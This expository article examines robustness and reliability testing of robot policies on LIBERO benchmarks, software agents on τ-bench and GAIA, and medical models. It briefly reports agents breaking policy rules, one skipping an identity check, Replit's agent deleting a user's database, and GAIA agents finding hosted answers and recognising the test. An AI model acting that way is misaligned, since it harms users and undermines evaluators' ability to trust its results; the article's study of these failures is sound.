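Testing each change at a single size shows only whether the limit is above or below that size. To locate the limit, the tester has to increase the change in steps.

LIBERO-Plus sorts its 10,030 test tasks into five levels of difficulty according to how many of four chosen models solved each task. Level 5 consists of the tasks that none of them solved. Success must therefore fall from one level to the next for those models. A deployer also can't use the levels to find out how many degrees a camera may turn before the robot fails.

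Measuring the change in centimetres is more useful. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, November 2026) re-tested π0.5 with the target object moved by fixed distances along each side of the table. It ran 20 episodes of each of the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, or 200 per distance.

| Distance moved | 0 cm | 7 cm | 14 cm | 21 cm | 28 cm | 35 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the x axis | 100% | 91% | 60% | 40% | 11% | 0% |
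| Along the y axis | 100% | 92% | 61% | 19% | 7% | 0% |

π0.5's limit is below 7 cm at a tolerance of 95%, and between 14 and 21 cm on both axes at a tolerance of 50%. The limit at 90% is unclear, because 91% success in 200 episodes is compatible with a true rate from about 86% to 94%. Direction also matters, since at 21 cm the model did twice as well along one axis as along the other.

The curve slopes gently, but it is an average over ten tasks. Each task could have a sudden drop at a different distance, as the all-or-nothing results on LIBERO-Goal suggest. Someone deploying a model for one task would need that task's curve.

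These figures also indicate that π0.5 adjusts to what it sees, at least over short distances, rather than merely replaying memorised movements. Allada and colleagues deliberately gave their program the wrong place to grasp and measured how often it still succeeded. On two tasks, it failed in every run once the error reached 4 cm. If π0.5 had reached for the remembered position, it should almost always have missed an object 7 cm away, but it succeeded about nine times in ten.

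The same may be true of the weaker models. Zhou and colleagues had published a similar curve, measured in unexplained "units". OpenVLA and π0 failed beyond 0.2 units, and π0.5 failed beyond 0.4. Singh and Kanjilal worked out from the files that 0.1 units is 7 cm. OpenVLA's limit on these tasks was therefore around 14 cm, although its 0% score for swapped objects suggests that it can't handle any movement.

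### What the average hides

LIBERO-PRO's public leaderboard ranks models by a total score, which is the mean over all five kinds of change and all four groups of tasks. OpenVLA's total is 0.52, and π0.5's is 0.53. Singh and Kanjilal split these totals into parts:

| Part of the test | Share of the total | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New look or wording, with the same layout and task | 40% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
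| New surroundings | 20% | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Moved objects or a changed task | 40% | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| **Total** | | **0.52** | **0.53** |

OpenVLA nearly always succeeds under some changes and never under others, so its total success rate of about half could mislead a reader who saw nothing else. Its average of 0.68 for new surroundings is also misleading, because the model scored between 0.85 and 0.98 on three groups of tasks and zero on the fourth.

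The total also makes two different models look the same. Suppose in some kitchen the objects have swapped places in nine jobs out of ten, and only their appearance has changed in the tenth. If we weight the scores to match, we would expect OpenVLA to succeed about 10% of the time and π0.5 about 28%. The leaderboard's weights reflect an arbitrary mix of tests, so the designer should publish the separate scores and let deployers apply their own weights.

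### Faults in the tests

A perturbation test can have faults that an ordinary test can't, because the tester has altered a task that used to work. LIBERO-PRO had several of these.

The changed tasks store the new instruction inside the task file, but the benchmark's loading program takes the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same. Many of the programs that run the test episodes therefore give the robot the old instruction and then check the new goal. If the old instruction was to fetch the soup and the new goal is to fetch the butter, a robot that followed its instruction perfectly would score zero. The fault also affects the rewording test, because a robot that receives the original wording is repeating the original test.

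Singh and Kanjilal cite an independent re-test of π0.5 in which passing the correct instruction raised its success on changed tasks from 4% to 26%, compared with 1% on the leaderboard. The re-test's figures come from a discussion thread on the project's code page, and Singh and Kanjilal did not repeat the runs. They also couldn't establish which instruction the other models on the leaderboard had received, so OpenVLA's zero on changed tasks is poor evidence that it can't follow a new instruction. Even with the correct instruction, π0.5's 26% is low, and it scored only 10% on LIBERO-Object, where Fei and colleagues had found models ignoring their instructions.

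*MiniWAM* (2026), a paper on a different robot model, reports a related problem in LIBERO-Plus, where some instructions include fragments of file names that describe the camera, texture or layout. The researchers removed these fragments before testing. Leaving them in would change the wording along with the camera in every camera test, so a tester could blame the camera for a failure caused by the text.

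Some of the objects that LIBERO-PRO moved were also impossible to handle. When the target moved 35 cm along the x axis, it was out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. Along the y axis, the files for the largest moves sometimes put the basket off the table, and one file would not load. At 35 cm along either axis, no policy could have succeeded in more than half of the episodes. Removing the impossible episodes raised the score of Singh and Kanjilal's own model from 45% to 83% along the x axis, while π0.5 still scored zero. The impossible episodes had therefore made the two models look more alike than they were.

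Other changes left some tasks unchanged. For example, the test of new surroundings moves each task to a living-room table, but five of the LIBERO-10 tasks were already set there.

Testers should also remeasure the unperturbed score with their own set-up. OpenVLA's was 97% in LIBERO-PRO, 76.5% in LIBERO-Plus and 64.6% in LIBERO-Pro2.0. The last figure covers only eight tasks, but the first two cover the same four groups of tasks, so the versions of the model or the test programs must have differed. Subtracting a perturbed score in one paper from an unperturbed score in another could therefore give a meaningless result. Singh and Kanjilal avoided this problem by also running π0.5 on the original tasks, where it succeeded in all 200 episodes.

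### Training on varied scenes

If models fail because each object was always in the same place during training, an obvious remedy is to move the objects around. Singh and Kanjilal did this for their model, RageVLA, without recording any new demonstrations. Their software cuts each demonstration into phases, such as approaching and grasping, and links each phase to the object involved. It then puts the object somewhere else and recalculates the gripper's path:

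new gripper pose = new object pose × (old object pose)⁻¹ × old gripper pose

A pose is a position and an orientation. The formula preserves the gripper's movement relative to the object, so if the mug moves 10 cm left and turns 30 degrees, the grasp moves and turns with it. The software runs each new path in the simulator and keeps it only if the task succeeds. This produced 132,610 training episodes. The team also moved tasks to other rooms and tables, and had a language model write 20 paraphrases of each instruction.

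RageVLA has 0.21 billion parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for π0.5. It scored 0.55 on moved objects and changed tasks, five times π0.5's score on the leaderboard. Some of that lead comes from the instruction fault, because RageVLA received the correct instructions. The displacement test is a fairer comparison, since both models ran in the same set-up. With the target 28 cm away along the x axis, RageVLA succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 11% for π0.5.

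RageVLA also has a separate component that finds the objects in the camera image and lists their positions. To check that the policy relies on this list, the researchers gave each object another object's position in the list and left the images unchanged. Success on the original layouts fell from 97% to 22%. A policy replaying memorised movements would still have done well on these layouts, so RageVLA does act on the positions it receives. The experiments do not separate the benefit of the list from that of the varied data.

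The improvement did not extend to conditions that stayed fixed in training. The team never varied the objects' colours or textures, and on the long tasks RageVLA succeeded only 45% of the time when the objects looked different, compared with 92% for π0.5.

Fei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied episodes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% under new starting poses, which the extra training did not include. The training cameras were also only about 5 degrees from the test cameras, so the higher score partly reflects familiar conditions, a milder form of the problem with the original LIBERO.

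LIBERO-Pro2.0 independently tested the retrained model on its own set of changes. When the change came before the episode, the retrained model averaged 59.2% and the version without the extra training averaged 59.3%. The improvement of nearly 12 points on LIBERO-Plus did not carry over to this similar test. Designers who train on a benchmark's perturbations therefore need to test on a second set that they have not trained on.

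### Changes during an episode

In all the tests so far, the tester changes the scene and then lets the robot start. In a real kitchen, someone may move the mug while the robot is reaching for it. LIBERO-Pro2.0 has 22 changes that the tester makes before an episode and adds 20 that happen during it. It tests 17 policies on eight tasks. Changes during the episode lowered success rates by 26.5 percentage points on average, with drops of 16.7 to 32.5 points for individual policies.

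Testing a robot model with a change made before it starts can't replace testing it with the same change made midway. LingBot-VA, a model that also predicts how the scene will develop, succeeded 56.7% of the time when the researchers moved the destination (a plate, for instance) before the start, but only 29.2% when they moved it midway. With camera changes, it succeeded only 6.3% of the time when the change came before the start, but 60.8% when it came midway. Perhaps the arm had often found the object by the time the camera moved.

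The researchers also tried pausing the arm after a disturbance, which raised π0.5's success rate from 73.8% to 92.7%, close to its 93.3% without any disturbance. Three other policies gained between 24 and 28 percentage points, but OpenVLA-OFT lost 16. Some of the disturbances are temporary, such as a blocked view or a delay in carrying out commands, and the pause may have helped only by letting these pass. If so, it would not help with a mug that has moved permanently.

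Training on such changes helped π0.5 on tasks it wasn't fine-tuned on, but very unevenly. After fine-tuning on eight other tasks with ten episodes each, its average success rate over five kinds of change rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. About two-thirds of that gain came from learning to avoid obstacles, where its success rate rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With a changed camera, it still succeeded only 20.8% of the time.

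The team learned from the earlier faults and checked its 1,648 altered tasks by hand. In each of six rounds, it ran π0.5 twice on every altered task, watched the videos, and corrected or removed tasks that didn't work. The six rounds produced 19,776 runs and more than 82 hours of video.

The policies may still have been less robust to combined changes. Five policies each succeeded about 70% of the time or more under four separate changes, but three combinations of those changes cut every policy's success rate to between 9% and 13%. The researchers conclude that robustness to single changes does not carry over to combinations. That may be right, but there were only eight test tasks, and a policy that always solved one of them and never the others would score 12.5%. All five policies scored suspiciously close to that figure. The combinations may have made the other seven tasks impossible, and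 the 1,648 tasks the team checked seem to have contained only single changes.

A very low score does not prove that a task is impossible. Under one change to how the robot's commands were carried out, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded 5% of the time or less, but X-VLA succeeded 71.7% of the time and LingBot-VA 86.7%, so the tasks were feasible. To check whether the other seven tasks are feasible under the three combinations, a tester could write a simple program that is given the objects' true positions, as Allada and colleagues did, and see whether it can complete them.

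## Repeating, rewording and breaking the task: software agents

Testers can perturb a software agent's task much as they perturb a robot's. They can also run exactly the same task again, which is hard to arrange with real mugs and tables. The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues, which found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, repeated tasks, reworded them and made the agents' tools fail. Reliability here means how consistently and predictably an agent succeeds across repeated runs and varied conditions, and how bounded the harm is when it fails. The team divided it into four dimensions, which it drew from safety practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

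| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when the wording, the data format or a tool changes? |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its success? |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how serious are the violations? |

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can apply this definition to agents yet. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure, and nobody can list all the requests it will receive. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) take a stricter view in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, where they consider a reliability claim valid only if it comes with a definition of failure,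 a statement of operating conditions and documented evidence. By that standard, the Princeton scores describe how agents behaved on two sets of tasks and can't serve as failure rates for a product.

### Two agents that succeed 80% of the time

The main measure of consistency compares repeated runs of the same task. Let p̂ₜ be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on task t, and T the number of tasks. Outcome consistency is

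C = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

Suppose an airline is choosing between two customer service agents. Agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the other 20%. Agent B solves every task 80% of the time, so each task contributes (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
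| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks solved in all of five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Tasks solved in at least one of five runs | 80% | 99.97% |

The airline can use agent A if it can work out which requests A will fail on. For example, if A fails whenever a booking has more than one passenger, the airline can send those bookings to its staff and let A handle the rest. This only works if the failures have something recognisable in common, because new requests will rarely match the test tasks exactly.

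Agent B may fail on any request, so the airline can't tell in advance which ones it will handle correctly. But B is the better choice if someone can check the results and failed attempts do no damage. A programmer could run B five times on a coding task and keep a version that passes the tests. For yes-or-no questions, the majority answer from five runs would be right 94% of the time. An airline can't repeat a refund request in this way, because each run could issue another refund.

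### The Princeton tests

The team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require several steps, such as searching the web and reading files, and a program compares each answer with the correct one. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written policy while it looks up and changes bookings. A program then compares the airline's database with its correct final state. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 had faults.

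The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which released them between March 2024 and May 2026. The protocol had four main parts:

1. **Repetition.** Each agent attempted each task five times. Where possible, the team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Runs can still differ, because tiny rounding errors depend on what else the provider's computers are doing. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so they ran with their defaults.
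2. **Rewording.** GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, fragments and typing errors.
3. **Tool faults.** Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
4. **New formats.** The software renamed fields and changed how data appeared, so that a departure at "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".

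The robustness scores are ratios. For example, the score for rewording is

accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on original tasks

with a maximum of 1. The agents also rated their own confidence after each task, and GPT-4o read the records of their work to look for broken rules. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The team reports safety separately, because averaging it with the rest could hide a rare disaster.

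### Accuracy and overall reliability

The study's public dashboard, Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives the scores averaged over both benchmarks. Seven of the models show the range:

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 17% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 62% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
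| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 53% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 47% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 79% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 71% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The team calls the gains in reliability small, but that depends on how one reads the scale. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.69 while failing five out of six tasks, so agents rarely score in the lower part of the scale. Between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the failure rate fell by about three-quarters, and the gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 fell by about half. Reliability improved less than the success rate, but the difference is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

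Reliability improved more on τ-bench than on GAIA. On τ-bench, overall reliability rose from 0.81 for GPT-5.2 to 0.89 for GPT-5.5. On GAIA, the team reports that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. For GPT-5.5, this depends on the earlier model used for comparison, since Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists GPT-5.5 at 0.79 and the standard version of GPT-5.2 at 0.72. The team suggests that τ-bench's narrow range of possible actions may make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended searches leave more ways to fail.

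### Repeated runs

On GAIA, outcome consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. These scores are easier to interpret as disagreements. With five runs per task, the chance that two different runs of the same task have different outcomes is

(5/8) × (1 − C)

Two runs disagree about 10% of the time at 0.84 and about 26% of the time at 0.58. At 0.58, a deployer who tried a task once would learn little about how the next run would go.

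A high consistency score can also come from failing the same tasks repeatedly. According to Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, the model solved only 20.5% of the airline tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.76. An agent with accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.35 for this model and zero for an agent that succeeds half the time. It is therefore better to compare the consistency of agents with similar accuracy, or to look at how many tasks each agent solved every time.

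The number of runs matters too. Agent B's true consistency is 0.36, but in a small number of runs it will often succeed every time by luck. If K is the number of runs and p the true success rate, the average measured score is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

Agent B would score about 0.49 with five runs and 0.57 with three. The paper specifies five runs, but the dashboard's current τ-bench figures appear to come from three. The dashboard lists GPT-5.2's accuracy as 60.3%, which matches 47 successes out of 78 attempts (26 tasks run three times). Five runs would give 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to 60.3%. The τ-bench consistency scores are therefore probably too high.

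An earlier version of the study had the opposite problem, because a mistake in the formula gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs did not all have the same outcome. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore looked as erratic as one that succeeded three times. The team corrected the formula after four readers pointed out the mistake. The old scores are still informative, because they equal the share of tasks with five identical outcomes. An older table on Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned airline tasks lists 13 agents with scores from 0.31 to 0.77. The least consistent agent had the same outcome in all five runs on 8 of the 26 tasks, and the most consistent on 20.

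Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this may be because a large model can solve a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one.

The team also compared the agents' routes to their answers. One measure compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs. Another counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. If an agent searches, reads, searches and reads in one run, but searches twice and then reads twice in another, the first measure gives a perfect 1 and the second gives 0.5. On GAIA, agents scored 0.71 to 0.90 on the first and 0.53 to 0.79 on the second. The researchers take the gap as a sign of unstable planning. That may be partly right, but lower scores on the second measure are to be expected anyway, because it counts differences in order as well as in the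 choice of actions.

When an agent takes different steps on each run of a task, the variation matters most to a deployer who has to audit what the agent did. It can also make costs hard to predict. On GAIA, resource consistency, which covers quantities such as cost and running time, ranged from 0.54 to 0.77. This score is e to the power of minus the relative spread, so runs of the same task typically varied by about 26% to 62% of the average.

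### Rewording, new formats and broken tools

On GAIA, the median agent kept only 82% of its successes when GPT-4o reworded the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 69%, so its accuracy fell from 47% to about 32%. Newer models generally did better, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy still fell from 79% to about 70%. By contrast, every agent kept at least 91% of its successes when the data formats changed, and 13 of the 15 kept at least 97% when tools failed. The main exception was GPT-5.2, which kept 62% when tools failed.

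Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents tolerate technical faults better than rewording. They suggest that rewording causes losses on GAIA because an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search, and each later step then builds on the misunderstanding. On τ-bench, a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid actions, and most of the leading models lost little.

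The two tests were not equally severe, though. In the pseudocode for the fault test, the software that triggers a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The chance that a fault actually reaches the agent is therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% per call

About 90% of these faults are timeouts, refusals and error messages, which signal that something is wrong. The rest are truncated, garbled or empty results, which an agent could mistake for a real answer. Replit's agent deleted its user's database after some queries returned nothing, so empty results are worth testing separately. The high scores show that most agents cope with occasional and mostly obvious faults.

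The rewording test also has a weakness, because a paraphrase can change the task. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. Other paraphrases may have lost a detail that the agent needed, and the test would then count GPT-4o's mistake as the agent's failure. Someone should read the paraphrases, or at least a sample, before the test.

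Capping the scores at 1 also biases them slightly downward, because chance can lower a score but can't raise it above 1. This bias can't easily explain a typical loss of 18%, but a score of 0.97 may reflect no real loss.

### Confidence and broken rules

To measure calibration, the researchers grouped each agent's tasks by stated confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of tasks the agent got right. The score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by group size. It ranges from 0.36 to 0.93 across the 15 agents, and recent models score clearly higher. However, their confidence has not become reliably better at distinguishing successes from failures. To measure this, the researchers took every pair of one success and one failure and counted how often the agent had been more confident about the success. Guessing would give 0.5. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored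 0.77, while the much more accurate Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 0.57.

The safety score uses the standard formula for risk:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its airline runs, with an average severity of 0.70 out of 1, so its safety score was 0.55. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96. The most common violation was a financial mistake, such as refunding the wrong amount.

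These scores may make violations look milder than they were. GPT-4o rated severity from 0 to 10 and was told that 6 to 8 meant "high" severity, which included exposing personal data. When the researchers converted the ratings into weights, they treated 5.5 to 8 as medium and gave it half the maximum weight. The sample is also small for detecting rare violations. By the rule of three, an agent that broke no rule in 78 independent runs could still have a violation rate of nearly 4%.

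### Faulty answer keys in τ-bench

Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks contained errors. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel a flight when the airline's policy prohibited it, so an agent that correctly refused would fail. A few tasks involved requests to change flights on dates that had already passed.

The team tested GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting on all 50 tasks, and its accuracy was 51.6%, according to Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page for the original benchmark. Its accuracy on the 26 sound tasks was 67.7%. These figures imply that the model "solved" about 34% of the faulty ones.

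Wrong answer keys can also make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent says it is 90% confident on every task and gets 90% of the sound tasks right, but is marked wrong on all 24 others because their keys are wrong. Its measured success rate would be 47%, and its calibration score would drop from 1 to 0.57. The actual effect on GPT-5.2 was smaller. Its calibration was 0.68 on the full set and 0.81 on the sound tasks. Removing the faulty tasks did not reliably improve consistency. One might expect this, because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times will be marked wrong all five times if the key is wrong.

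Removing tasks also makes the scores coarser. With only 26 left, each task is worth almost 4 percentage points, so the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro's 82.1% and GPT-5.5's 79.5% on τ-bench is less than one task.

GAIA had a different fault, which favoured the agents. The correct answer to each question was in a file that the agent could open, and some agents visited websites that host the answers. Agents could also tell from the names of other files that they were taking the GAIA test. The Princeton team fixed these problems before it produced its final results, along with a missing component that had made agents fail every task with a spreadsheet. According to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page, the team had already withdrawn results for one τ-bench agent in December 2025 because the demonstrations in the agent's instructions included test examples.

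### Whether reliability needs its own score

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover little of what agents do. They also used only one scaffold (the program that connects the model to its tools) per benchmark, and a different scaffold might change the results. Using GPT-4o to judge safety adds errors. Other researchers might reasonably choose different measures or combine them differently. Agents in real use may run at a higher temperature to improve accuracy, in which case the study may overestimate their consistency.

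The researchers also answer two objections. One is that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, but reply that no current agent comes close to that accuracy on realistic tasks. Below 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as A and B do.

The study's data support the objection more than this reply suggests. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92, and the six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable. This is partly because a third of the reliability score is the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so an overconfident agent can raise its reliability score just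 by solving more tasks.

The separate measures are harder to replace with accuracy. On GAIA, one agent with 26% accuracy had an outcome consistency of 0.82, while GPT-5.5, with 63% accuracy, had 0.60. Accuracy on the original wording also doesn't show how much accuracy an agent will lose when a customer phrases the request differently. An agent with perfect accuracy may still break rules while completing a task. In one of the paper's examples, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking number. The caller is the real customer, but a thief could get past the agent the same way.

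The second objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who asks for party ideas doesn't want the same list every time, and an agent that tries different routes may get past an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one. The researchers agree and suggest that deployers leave out or reweight measures that don't suit their purpose. This is sensible, but it makes the overall score, like LIBERO-PRO's total, an arbitrary mix. Deployers should instead set a minimum for each measure that matters to them.

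### Measuring recovery from errors

None of the twelve measures directly records whether an agent recovers after something goes wrong. Pan and colleagues propose adding recoverability to the four dimensions, along with governability, which concerns human control of the system. They would also count an agent as successful if it notices that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the task to a person.

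The fault test comes closest to measuring recovery, but its score includes runs in which the agent never met a fault. Let q be the share of runs in which at least one fault reaches the agent, R the robustness score, and r the share of successes that survive a fault. If faults strike easy and hard tasks equally often, then

R = 1 − q × (1 − r), so r = 1 − (1 − R)/q

If an agent makes 20 tool calls per task, a 2.1% chance of a fault per call gives q ≈ 35%. A robustness score of 0.95 then gives r ≈ 0.86, so when the agent met a fault, it failed about one in seven of the tasks it would otherwise have solved. Testers could publish this figure if they recorded which runs contained a fault.

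Recovery from the agent's own mistakes needs a different test. Rabanser and colleagues leave this question open, asking, for instance, what a saved checkpoint must contain for an agent to resume its work without contradicting itself. They also want to separate errors that a retry would fix from lasting blind spots. Repeated runs already help, since a task that an agent fails in all five runs is more likely to be a blind spot than one it fails in only two.

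A tester could adapt τ-bench by starting the agent halfway through a task, with the wrong flight already booked, and measuring how often it notices and corrects the booking. τ-bench's existing program could check the final database. The tester should also check each action the agent takes, because an agent that cancels the right booking by mistake and then restores it would pass the database check, even though a real airline might have sold the seat in the meantime.

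## Whether test results carry over to real use

An agent that passes every airline task in τ-bench has dealt only with customers played by a language model. Whether it would do as well with real passengers is a question of external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. The question arises only if the test itself worked, unlike the robot tests that gave a model one instruction and checked for another. But a sound test can still mislead, for three reasons:

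1. The test sampled the wrong conditions. The simulated customers might all write fluent English, for example, while many passengers don't.
2. The test measured the wrong outcome. The agent might leave the database in the correct state but explain itself so badly that the passenger phones the airline anyway.
3. People or procedures around the model changed the result. The agent might find the right flight, and the passenger might misread the message and turn it down.

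If a test differs from real use only in its conditions, a deployer who knows the mix of conditions in use can reweight the scores to match, as in the satellite image example. Reweighting can't correct for a test that measures the wrong outcome, or for what people do with the model's output.

### Whether one unfamiliar test predicts another

Designers often test a model on one dataset unlike its training data, and take a good score as a sign that it will handle other unfamiliar data. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, checked this assumption on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. They fine-tuned seven models from two openly available families, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion), on at most 128 examples from one dataset. They then tested each model on that dataset and on seven others.

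The table shows the accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on SNLI, a dataset of sentences based on image captions. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (the familiar data) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI (many genres of speech and writing) | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE (general) | 70.7% | 70.9% |
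| HANS (built to defeat simple shortcuts) | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI (written to fool earlier models) | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS (misleading paraphrases) | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT and OLMo2 perform almost equally well on the familiar data, but OPT does better on SciTail and OLMo2 does better on PAWS, so a designer's preference would depend on which of these was chosen as the unfamiliar test. Across all seven models, the published accuracies give a correlation of 0.97 between MNLI and RTE, but −0.69 between SciTail and PAWS.

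Correlations like these partly reflect the fact that some models are simply better than others. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues followed one model at a time through its fine-tuning. At each checkpoint, they predicted the model's accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset from its accuracy on the familiar one, and recorded how far the prediction was off:

residual = actual accuracy − predicted accuracy

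The correlation between the residuals for two datasets is called a partial correlation. It is positive if the checkpoints that do surprisingly well on one dataset also do surprisingly well on the other. Boglioni and colleagues found strong positive partial correlations for some pairs of datasets and negative ones for others. The same pair could be positively correlated in one model and negatively in another, and neither model size nor the choice of training data explained the pattern.

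Some of this disorder is to be expected, because OPT scored close to chance on PAWS, WNLI and ANLI, and the residuals of a model at chance are mostly noise. The models are also old and small by current standards, the study covers a single task, and the researchers couldn't establish whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining. Still, it is hard to dispute the advice that a claim about generalisation should rest on several unfamiliar datasets, since a model that does well on one may score no better than chance on the next.

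### Slides from other hospitals

Results may carry over better between tests for the same weakness. Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of stained tissue, and foundation models can now analyse digital images of these slices. Hospitals differ in their staining, scanners, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), so images of the same disease may look unlike those a model was trained on. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) measured how well 20 models withstand such differences. The models' rankings on three benchmarks agreed closely, with a correlation of about 0.90.

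The same paper cites evidence that a model's internal representation of a slide usually reveals which medical centre the slide came from. This becomes dangerous when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. Suppose 90% of the cancerous slides come from hospital A and 90% of the healthy ones from hospital B. A model that recognised only the hospital would be right 90% of the time on held-out slides from the same mix, but it would call every slide from hospital A cancerous.

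Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve pathology foundation models on four datasets under eleven kinds of image change. They trained a simple classifier on each model's output without changing the model itself. They then measured the classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, and averaged it over changes of increasing strength.

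| What changed | Examples | Typical average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Noise, brightness, compression | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Colour | Variation in the stain | 0.6 to 0.75 |
| Geometry | Blur, rotation, cropping, zoom | 0.8 to 1.0 |

Some models did worse than guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. That can happen because the testing software searches, within each limit on strength, for the version of the change that harms the model most. Noise from a real scanner isn't selected this way, although the paper describes the changes as clinically realistic. The pixel scores are therefore closer to a measure of a model's resistance to attack than of its performance on an ordinary bad scan.

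The team's other test is more relevant to a hospital. The team sorted the images into five clusters by similarity, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth. The average AUC was lower than with a random split, by 0.02 on one dataset and by 0.23 on another, PanNuke. In PanNuke, images from the same patients had appeared in both training and test data, so part of that drop corrects a score that had been too high. Larger models were not reliably better. The correlation between a model's size and its AUC on the held-out clusters was only 0.22, and the gains levelled off beyond about 600 million parameters. Yajnik and colleagues treat the clusters as a stand-in for different hospitals, but a cluster may reflect a type of tissue instead, so a hospital would still need to test the model on its own slides.

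### Measuring the wrong outcome

The best-known medical warning about test results concerns a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many American hospitals, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The tool was a logistic regression, a formula that adds weighted measurements to produce a risk score, rather than a foundation model. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers who checked the tool on nearly 40,000 hospital stays found an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

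Much of the gap came from what Epic had counted as sepsis. It relied on billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, add that the tool used antibiotics as a predictor. Such a tool can score well by detecting treatment that a doctor has already started, which doesn't help the doctor. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition of sepsis and ignored scores from after a clinician had acted. In their hospital, the tool raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis later in their stay.

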